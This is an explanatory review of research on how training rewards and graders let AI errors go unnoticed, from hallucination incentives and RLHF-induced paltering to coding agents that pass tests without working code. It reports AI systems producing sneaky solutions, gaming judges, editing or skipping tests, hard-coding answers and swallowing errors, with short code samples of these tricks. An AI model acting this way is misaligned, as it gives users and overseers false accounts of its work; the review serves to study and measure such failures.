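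The wrong answers from self-play are more likely to fool people, because they are tidy and contain ordinary arithmetic mistakes. But Zhou did not test them on people, and anyone who worked through the problem would probably notice that the answer was wrong. The extra false claims in the medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study may be harder to spot. Crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most factual errors, and few patients could check a long medical answer claim by claim.

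In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether people also miss the errors that a model judge misses. At OpenAI, they trained a model to solve grade-school mathematics problems in two roles. It earned a reward for convincing a much smaller judge, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the "sneaky" role. They then trained a new judge on these solutions and repeated the process.

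Over successive rounds, contractors working under a time limit became worse at judging the sneaky solutions and better at judging the helpful ones. So errors optimised to fool a small model also became harder for hurried people to spot. But the model was instructed to produce errors, so we can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary training would make errors harder to spot. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge design flaws in the pilot study that tested the sneaky solutions.

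They also tested a variant without roles, which was closer to ordinary training because the reward was just the judge's score. The model learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy eventually collapsed in many of the runs. But in a pilot study with similar flaws, the contractors' ability to judge its solutions did not change significantly from round to round. This result is the most direct evidence here on whether optimising for a model judge also hides errors from people, and it gives no clear sign of that.

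Another experiment used no judge and rewarded only correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors, who had 45 seconds for each solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them. Solutions can therefore become harder to check even when the reward doesn't depend on convincing anyone.

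## Vague, hedged and shorter answers

A model that isn't sure of a fact can guess, admit that it doesn't know, or say something too vague to be wrong. The scoring rule largely determines which of these it learns. If a test marks answers only as right or wrong, "I don't know" scores zero, so the model does better by guessing. If the score is the share of claims that are true, the model can raise it by leaving out claims it's unsure of.

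### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue against right-or-wrong grading. *Nature* published a revised version as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The researchers use "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood, usually a confident one, and argue that some hallucinations are unavoidable unless the model abstains. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it never saw. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the researchers expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Later training can't supply the missing facts, but it could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, therefore concludes in a summary for general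 readers, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, that hallucinations are not inevitable.

Most tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so even a one-in-a-thousand guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer with hallucinations may earn 5 or 6.

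Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

o4-mini is the more accurate of the two models, but it also gives almost four times as many wrong answers as the other. The grader marks those answers wrong, so the errors aren't hidden from it. But users have no answer key, and when a model always guesses, they lose the warning that "I don't know" would give them.

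### What a wrong answer should cost

The obvious remedy is to deduct $L$ points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average, which beats abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

For a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above $t$, the penalty for a wrong answer should therefore be $L = t/(1-t)$. This is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Such penalties are common in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can use it to decide whether to guess. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt this, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if it conflicts with their scores on those benchmarks.

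They tested how the scoring rule affects the case for a simple safeguard. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it abstained. The questions in these runs did not mention the scoring rule:

| Model | Accuracy without safeguard | Accuracy with safeguard | Penalised score without | Penalised score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
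| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

In every model, the safeguard lowers accuracy but raises the penalised score, which deducts 1 point per wrong answer. A developer who watches only accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard.

With open rubrics, the safeguard helped at every penalty, including zero. But at zero the second step picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so that result is little evidence about abstention. Without the safeguard, stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so good behaviour under an open rubric may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

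The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every wrong answer. If it catches only a share $c$ and accepts the rest, while still accepting all correct answers, guessing pays whenever

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > cL - (1-c).$$

With a penalty of 3 points and a catch rate of 50%, the threshold for answering falls from 75% to 50%. If the catch rate is below 25%, the threshold is negative and the model should always guess. Penalties therefore work well on tests with an answer key but could fail with raters like the crowd workers who missed most factual errors. Kalai and colleagues note that even benchmarks with answer keys often use a language model as the grader, which sometimes accepts a wrong answer.

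### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A biography or an explanation can be partly right, so researchers usually split it into short factual claims and check each against search results or an encyclopedia. VeriScore, a widely used tool, has one language model extract the claims that can be checked and another compare them with web pages. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give the standard definitions. If an answer makes $T$ claims, of which the evidence supports $S$, and a good answer should contain $K$ claims, then

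$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision $P$ is the share of claims that are true, recall $R$ measures how much of the wanted amount the answer supplies, and $F_1$ is high only if both are. Suppose that a reader wants 20 facts about a company. One model makes 20 claims, 14 of them true, while another makes five safe claims, all true:

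| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 true claims out of 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 true claims out of 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The short answer has the highest precision but the lowest F1. This reversal depends on $K$, the number of facts the reader wants. If the reader wanted only five, the short answer would have an F1 of 1.00 and the long one 0.82. The short answer stays ahead until the reader wants eight or more.

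Researchers often set $K$ to the median number of claims that a group of models makes, regardless of what a particular question requires. This kind of recall also counts any true claim, even one the reader didn't need. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) instead extract a list of facts from documents about the question and measure how many the answer covers. A model judge rates how relevant and central each fact is, so omitting a person's profession lowers the score more than omitting a minor award.

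Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do better on precision than on recall. That holds for all six models on biographies and on a set of mixed instructions, but on LongFact, a set of questions about specific topics, three of the six had higher recall. The absolute scores are also hard to interpret, because claims missing from the retrieved documents lowered a model's precision even if nothing contradicted them. This is largely why no model had a precision above 14.1% on biographies. The comparison between models is more useful, and it shows that longer answers aren't necessarily more complete in proportion to their length. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the most and had the highest recall, 44.4%, but the lowest precision, 28.6%. GPT-4o-mini made about a third fewer claims but had nearly the same recall, 42.6%, and the highest precision, 38.6%.

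### Training on factuality scores

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) at Meta used VeriScore as a reward for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They report that rewarding factuality alone can teach a model to write much shorter answers, because one correct fact is far easier to produce than 50 without a mistake. Such a reward can also favor long answers that are true but irrelevant. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The model disclosed that it lacked details, but the score rewarded it for the irrelevant facts.

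Their full reward for a well-formed answer is

$$\frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(\text{answer preferred to reference}).$$

The fraction is nearly the same as precision, the logarithm rewards detail, and the last term adds a bonus if a model judge prefers the answer over one from a reference model. Chen and colleagues tried different combinations on six benchmarks. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred an answer over the original model's.

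| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

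The precision reward alone did not make answers less detailed. One reason may be the extra 1 in the denominator, which gives an answer with five claims, all true, a score of 0.83 and one with 20 claims, all true, a score of 0.95. But answers became less relevant, and adding a reward for detail made this worse because the model inserted more true but general statements. The relevance term in the reward solved the problem and lowered precision only slightly.

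The clearest loss of detail came before any reinforcement learning, when Chen and colleagues trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten answers to each question. Selecting for precision raised it from 45.0% to 55.9% but also made the answers shorter, and the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

With the precision and relevance rewards, supported claims rose while unsupported ones fell by half. Leaving claims out can't explain both changes, so the model seems to have fixed errors. The main doubt is about the measurements, because no people checked the claims, and training and evaluation both followed VeriScore's procedure, although they used different models to extract and check claims.

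Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce Chen and colleagues' method or the four others they tried. Their version of it raised precision on biographies only from 35.8% to 36.9%, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer. They used about a tenth of the original training, so this doesn't refute the published result. But even with the relevance term, 36% of the trained model's biographies contained true claims that were irrelevant to the question. Across all the methods that produced long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points.

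Another of the five methods, KnowRL, rewards abstention directly. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and admitting ignorance earns 1, so guessing scores better on average only if the guess is more than two-thirds likely to be right. On questions it mostly can't answer, a small model can easily score well by refusing everything, and several of Amatya and colleagues' runs collapsed into refusals. The version that KnowRL's developers released refuses most SimpleQA questions. Its score rose from 2.00 to 5.71 only because the metric leaves refusals out of the denominator.

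An all-or-nothing reward also favours short answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 if the evidence supports everything in the answer and 0 otherwise. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being true, a five-claim answer earns the reward 59% of the time and a 20-claim answer only 12% of the time. To preserve correct answers, the method relies on the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses a checklist of facts and separate rewards for general quality, format and brevity.

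### When the reward counts only coverage

The opposite mistake is to reward only what an answer includes. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to satisfy as many medical criteria as possible, much as Mahmoud and colleagues had done. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the answers became nearly four times as long, and the share of sentences that were both correct and necessary fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. A model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 3.1% of the time.

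Their remedy is to use an F-score that combines coverage and precision as the reward. A model judge matches each sentence to the criteria it helps satisfy, and sentences addressing the same criterion share the credit, so repetition adds little. A sentence counts towards precision only if it receives enough credit and is factually correct. With this reward, coverage reached 32.5%, precision 53.2% and the win rate 68.0%, and the answers were about 45% longer than the original model's.

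How the reward combines precision and recall also matters. An answer that gives one of 20 wanted claims, and gets it right, has perfect precision and 5% recall, which average 0.53. An answer with 50% on both averages 0.50. F1 gives them 0.10 and 0.50, so the short answer no longer scores higher. When Ryu and colleagues used a plain average as the reward, coverage reached 26.2%, compared with 32.5% under F1, while precision was about 2 points higher. These results come from model judges, but they are consistent with the arithmetic, which shows that extra precision can offset missing content under a plain average.

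### Shorter answers that lose little

Shorter answers can also be better. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base the final answer on the reliable steps. To make the training data, they chose the labels with VeriScore and had GPT-5 rewrite the original answers to remove or soften anything that came from unreliable steps.

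Three Qwen models gave final answers that were 56% to 63% shorter, yet their F1 scores rose. The 8-billion-parameter model's average went from 65.6 to 70.6. A version trained to abstain when it was likely to be wrong scored only 30.2, because refusing a whole question also discards the parts that the model could have answered correctly. The shortening seems to have been selective rather than a general tendency toward brevity. Answers became shorter when Luo and colleagues changed labels from reliable to unreliable, and longer when they made the opposite change.

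This is good evidence that a model can leave out mostly false or doubtful material. It doesn't rule out the loss of useful material, because recall stops rising once an answer contains $K$ true claims. If $K$ is 20, an answer could go from 40 true claims to 20 without any loss of recall, though a reader who wanted all 40 would notice the difference.

### Empty and evasive language

Claim counts can miss vague language altogether. VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked, so replacing a doubtful date with "in recent years" may remove a false claim without adding one. *Machine Bullshit*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, examines such language directly. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to truth. They compared Llama models before and after RLHF on shopping conversations, on their own BullshitEval set of 2,400 scenarios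 for 100 kinds of AI assistant, and on political questions. The table gives the reported increases in frequency:

| Category | Meaning | Shopping | BullshitEval | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent wording with no substance | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Paltering | True statements that create a false impression | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
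| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

OpenAI's o3-mini classified the answers using written definitions of each category. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, people agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). o3-mini matched the majority's verdict 70% to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of people agreed. The boundaries between categories are therefore unclear, and small changes are less reliable than the large ones in the shopping task. The models had also learned from the simulated shoppers in Liang and colleagues' earlier experiment, so the results outside shopping show how far the habits they learned there spread, not what ordinary annotators would reward.

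A more controlled test varied what the model knew about a feature the shopper wanted. When the product information didn't specify whether the product had the feature, the model said so 62.3% of the time before RLHF on satisfaction and 9.7% afterwards. Claims that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Even when the information showed that the product lacked the feature, the model claimed the product had it 67.9% of the time after RLHF, up from 11.8%.

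The model apparently still had the information. Liang and colleagues estimated its belief $p$ from the probability it gave to "true" in a multiple-choice question, and compared this with its explicit claim $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. An honest model scores near 0, as does one that systematically states the opposite of what it believes, while a model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores near 1. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. This fits a model that stopped reporting what it knew better than one that became confused, provided that multiple-choice probabilities are a fair measure of belief.

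Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of language lowered a shopper's benefit, holding the other three constant. After RLHF, the loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, on the same −1 to 1 scale as in their earlier experiment. The loss from weasel words was 0.15 before RLHF and disappeared afterwards. Vague answers may have done less damage after RLHF because the alternative was usually a confident falsehood, but a regression like this can't confirm that.

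### When hedging is repair

Counting weasel words can't show whether a hedge was justified. In one example from *Machine Bullshit*, an assistant says studies suggest a product may help in some cases. That is evasive if the studies found no benefit, but accurate if their results were mixed. Hedges are useful to the user if the model hedges more on the questions it is more likely to get wrong.

This match is called calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain, and a model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model that becomes calibrated has fixed something even if it gets no more answers right, because its users can better tell which answers to check.

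Calibration alone doesn't make a model's hedges useful, however. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 answers right. One attaches "I'm about 60% sure" to every answer. The other assigns 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a user decide what to check, because its confident answers are 60 percentage points more accurate than its doubtful ones.

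The Brier score captures both properties. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence $p$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If answers given with confidence $p$ are correct with probability $q$, the expected score is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

A lower score is better. The squared term disappears when confidence matches accuracy, and the remainder is small when the model separates answers that are probably right from answers that are probably wrong. The model with the blanket hedge scores 0.24 and the other 0.15. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes training for models that work through long documents, with the Brier score as part of the reward. After finding that models frequently exploited the judge of correctness, its developers began screening answers for hedging and ambiguity before grading them, so a model has to commit to an answer and express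 its doubt in a separate confidence rating.

Some other measures, such as calibration error, are easier to game. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always states 0% confidence has zero calibration error if all its answers are wrong. If all its answers were right, it would never hallucinate but would have the worst possible calibration error.

Abstentions can be as informative as stated percentages. GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of the SimpleQA questions when the prompt said nothing about scoring, and 43% of those answers were correct. When Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess, it answered nearly everything. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong ones by 55.9, so only about 9% of the additional answers were right. The model had mostly been declining questions that it would have got wrong. Its accuracy also overtook o4-mini's, at 21.8% to 20.2%,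 so its lower score without the instruction reflected caution rather than less knowledge.

Vagueness can work in the same way. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The vaguer answer is better if the model can reliably give only the season, because an exact date would be a guess, but it withholds information if the model can reliably give the day. A rater who sees only the answer cannot tell which is the case. One way to find out is to ask the model again for its best guess at the exact date and check how often such guesses are right. Training on approval may remove both kinds of vagueness, because raters tend to prefer assertive answers.

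## Code that passes the check and still fails

A program leaves less room for vagueness than an essay because a computer can run it and check the result. Coding also separates the rater from the gold label. The rater is the set of tests that the model can see or that its reward depends on. The gold label comes from hidden tests or from a maintainer, who decides which changes enter a software project. When a program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, the visible tests have missed an error. Ordinary bugs can also cause this, so it does not by itself show concealment.

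### Ways to hide a failure in code

Suppose a shop needs a function for shipping costs, and the only visible test checks a 2 kg parcel to France:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight_kg, country):
    if weight_kg == 2 and country == "FR":
        return 11.50
    return 5.00
```

The function passes the test but is wrong for almost every other parcel. This is masking, because the error stays in the program and the special case keeps the test from reaching it.

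Programs report a failed step by raising an exception, which normally stops them. Catching the exception and discarding it is masking too:

```python
try:
    send_invoice(order)
except Exception:
    pass
```

If the mail server is down, the customer gets no invoice and nobody gets an error message. A default value in place of missing data can be harder still to notice:

```python
temperatures = [r.get("temperature", 0) for r in readings]
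average = sum(temperatures) / len(temperatures)
```

Every missing reading now counts as zero degrees, so a broken sensor distorts the average instead of stopping the program. This is a silent failure, where code runs without an error message but gives a wrong result. Using zero as the default masks the gap in the data, whereas dropping the incomplete readings without notice would be omission.

Finally, a model can tamper with the tests themselves:

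```python
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="unstable")
def test_refund_is_paid_only_once():
    ...
```

Skipping a test is omission, because the test that would show the failure never runs. Changing the test's expected value to match the program's wrong result is masking, because the test still runs but now passes.

Several of these patterns have legitimate uses. A program can safely ignore an error when deleting a temporary file that is already gone, and zero may be the right default for a count of late payments. The patterns also appear in working systems without any sign that a reward encouraged them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an audit function that counted only checks with the status "fail". Checks that crashed had the status "error", so the function left them out, and the audit reported that all its conditions held. In the same system, an automated tool added a setting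 to eight scripts without the import line it needed. In all eight, a guard caught the error and skipped the new validation step, while every test passed.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. Every correct program must fail these tests, so an ordinary bug can't explain a pass. The tasks are based on 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that a model in SWE-bench Verified receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and two sets of tests then grade its patch. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed.

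Zhong and colleagues made two altered versions of each task. One changed a single expected value in a test, for example from 4 to 5. The other kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. The researchers instructed the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong, so any pass counted as cheating.

GPT-5, the best of the eight models on the original tasks, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On contest problems with a changed value, it passed only 2.9%. Passing a test with a changed value is weaker evidence of cheating, because a model might take the test for a correction of the specification. Contradictory tests rule out that explanation, since code written without cheating cannot return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

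The models edited tests, wrote special cases for them, wrote code that returned different answers on successive calls, or created objects that counted as equal to anything. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which anyone comparing the test files would notice. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods regularly.

Some of the cheating also got past model judges. Two Claude models that checked records of the work for cheating caught 86% to 89% of it on the contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one missed case, the task was to stop the web framework Django from relying on outdated parameter names, and the altered test expected an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 gave it priority and justified this as backward compatibility. The judge accepted that argument, though Zhong and colleagues leave open whether the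 model made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

These rates measure how readily a model games tests it cannot pass honestly, so they don't show how often it does so on ordinary tasks. As with the booking tool that always failed in Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model cannot fix the problem, and its only honest option is to disclose it. When models could end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks.

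### Fitting the visible tests

Ordinary tasks have an honest solution, and hidden tests can show whether the model found it. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied a common setup in which one system writes a fix for a bug report and another writes a test from the same report. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 fixes passed the generated test, but 50 of these (22%) failed the benchmark's own tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33%) failed.

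Fixes that failed the generated test went back for revision. Of Claude's 220 such fixes, 22 passed the generated test after revision, but 14 of those still failed the benchmark's tests. The other eight passed, but the net gain was smaller because one of them had already passed the benchmark's tests before revision, and two fixes that had been correct before revision no longer were. Ahmed and colleagues did not separate faulty fixes from faulty generated tests.

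One of their examples is a real case of the misleading default value. Django had to display stored data as JSON. The revised code did this for ordinary data and passed the generated test, but when the conversion failed, it displayed the placeholder for an empty field instead of the original value, which the hidden test expected. An administrator looking at the page would have concluded that the field was empty.

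*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 larger tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected on the visible score and discarded the real compiler, so selection alone was enough to favour the lookup table.

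Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Much of the gap between the two scores looks like unfinished work, though Zhao and colleagues call all of it reward hacking.

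Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, separated the two more carefully by checking whether the requested product existed. They asked two coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library. They then ran 222 tests against a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In six runs the agents had no access to the tests. In the other twelve they could run the tests and see which ones failed, but they couldn't see the test code.

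Without the tests, the agents produced real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. With them, eleven of the twelve runs passed 221 or 222, and the agent in the twelfth never ran them. But in seven of the twelve runs, at least one of four main functions worked only in the demonstration page. The library's own version was either missing (omission) or present but unused (masking, because the library looks complete). When Ma and colleagues disabled the unused code for resizing columns in one of these libraries, all 29 resizing tests still passed.

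Access to the same tests also led to real fixes. Claude passed between 165 and 189 tests without access to the suite, and with access it passed all 222 in four runs where the demonstration page really used the library. The score therefore could not distinguish a finished library from one that only appeared finished. The experiment covered only one task, with three runs per agent and condition, so it provides little evidence of how common either outcome is.

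More recent agents still have these problems. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, reports that the builders fit the visible cases and deliver programs that look complete but do not work.

Strict hidden tests can still keep such tricks from inflating a benchmark score. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 programs that a model trained with reinforcement learning wrote for 175 contest problems, and found hard-coded sample answers or constant guesses in 60 of them. Of these, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other one also contained a correct general solution. Those 59 were 44% of the 134 programs that did not pass, so the model often resorted to test-specific answers when it failed. It gained almost nothing on the benchmark by doing so.

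### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Hidden tests can miss errors too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches written to fix 95 issues. GPT-5 and four Claude models wrote the patches, and the main analysis used those that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

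The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore rescaled the results so that human patches would score 100%. On this scale, the maintainers' approval rate for AI patches was still 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

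Many of the rejections have nothing to do with hidden errors. Maintainers could reject a patch for poor code quality, such as verbose code or a style that did not match the project's. Anyone who reads the patch can see these problems, and the tests were not meant to measure them. Rejections are more relevant when the patch broke other code or did not fix the reported bug. Such failures became more common between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the share of fully acceptable patches also rose substantially. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mainly in code quality, which means that problems were fixed rather than hidden.

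It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' approval, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release. METR warns that the agents, unlike human developers, had one attempt and no feedback, so better prompting might remove many of the problems. METR had also found a gap in an earlier study, but that study covered only 18 tasks and one model, and the reviewers were METR staff.

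### A crash replaced by a plausible number

In January 2026, Jamie Twiss argued in *IEEE Spectrum* that newer coding assistants were more likely to fail silently. Twiss, whose company builds credit-risk models, had written a short program that crashed because it referred to a column, "index_value", that did not exist. He gave the error message to several versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary. The GPT-4 models usually identified the missing column or added code that would report it. GPT-5 used each row's position in the table instead, so the program ran and filled the new column with numbers unrelated to the missing data.

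Twiss suggested that assistants learn this from users who accept code because it runs. That would be a clear case of models learning to hide errors rather than fix them, but the test can't show that it happened. It used a single bug, and the models differed in far more than how much user feedback they had learned from. The name "index_value" also makes the row's position a reasonable guess at what the programmer meant. And by asking for code alone, Twiss kept the models from explaining that the column did not exist, which would have been the most useful answer. A fairer test would use many kinds of missing data, with names that do not suggest a substitute, and would let the model ask a question.

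### How often a correct result hides a faulty program

Because these studies looked for failures, they may give the impression that most passing code is faulty. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) help balance that impression in *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*. They had DeepSeek V4 Flash turn word problems about costs, schedules and deliveries into equations and then into code that finds the best solution. An automatic check compared each numerical result with a known answer and accepted 359 of 801 outputs.

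Wu and colleagues then read all 359 accepted outputs and compared the equations and code with the original problem. Only 4, or 1.1%, contained an error that the check had missed. With a sample this size, the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 2.8%. In one of the four, the program left out a rule that required at least five large boxes, but the best solution used six anyway. In another, it misread a minimum order from a supplier, but the cheapest plan did not use the supplier that triggers the rule. These errors would matter if somebody ran the program with different prices or quantities.

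This low rate is a reason not to assume concealment whenever a result looks right. But comparing a precise number with a known answer is an unusually strict check, and Wu and colleagues had not trained the model against it, so training had not favoured errors that could pass it. A user with a new problem has no known answer to compare with, so any of the 442 rejected outputs that ran without an error message would have been a silent failure for that user.

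### Inability, instructions and imitation

Many silent failures probably come from misunderstanding the task. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that agents' wrong fixes were nearly identical across five runs of the same task, which suggests a stable misreading rather than bad luck. GPT-5 and Llama 4 also failed silently on many of the same tasks, and on eight tasks no model succeeded in any run. The obvious reading of those eight bug reports led away from the real fix. But on 16 tasks only one of the four models failed this way, so unclear bug reports are not the whole explanation.

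Zhao and colleagues also found that weaker models had larger gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, which suggests that ability matters. To see whether better tests would help, they added visible tests that combined features. The gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, so the agents could do the work once the tests covered it. It grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks, which suggests that those tasks were too hard.

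*ImpossibleBench* found the opposite, with more capable models generally cheating more. Cheating was also more common on tasks whose original versions were easier. The two results are compatible because a weak model leaves more work unfinished, while getting around a test can take skill and a good understanding of the code.

Instructions also have a large effect. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was as high as 92% under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and report flawed tests. Being asked to pass the tests doesn't fully explain the cheating, because the rate stayed above 85% when the prompt asked only for a function that met the specification and didn't mention passing the tests. Ma and colleagues' GPT-5.5 agent also left parts of its library unused under a prompt that described the tests as "a development aid, not as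 the goal".

A third possibility is that models imitate the code they learned from. Programmers often write catch-all handlers and convenient defaults, and a model may copy these habits without ever having been rewarded for hiding errors. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorts 170 security failures in agent-written code that passed its tests. The largest group is omissions, such as leaving out a security control that the task required but the existing code did not suggest. In four cases, the agent left an unsafe setting in the existing code unchanged. Omitting a safeguard that no test checks for is neglect, and these cases don't show that a reward for looking good caused it.

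### Experiments that change the training

None of these results isolates the effect of training. METR, Twiss, and Wu and colleagues examined what finished models produce. *ImpossibleBench* and *Building to the Test* varied the instructions or the access to tests. Ahmed and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues varied how a system revises or selects its code. To find out whether a flawed reward teaches a model to exploit its tests, researchers have to train models on that reward and measure correctness separately.

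*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which a player must combine given numbers to reach a target. Each model could rewrite both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test. Its reward depended on whether the test passed, but a separate check against the original problem measured whether the answer was right. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from this reward alone. The others got better at the game, even though cheating would have earned them the same reward.

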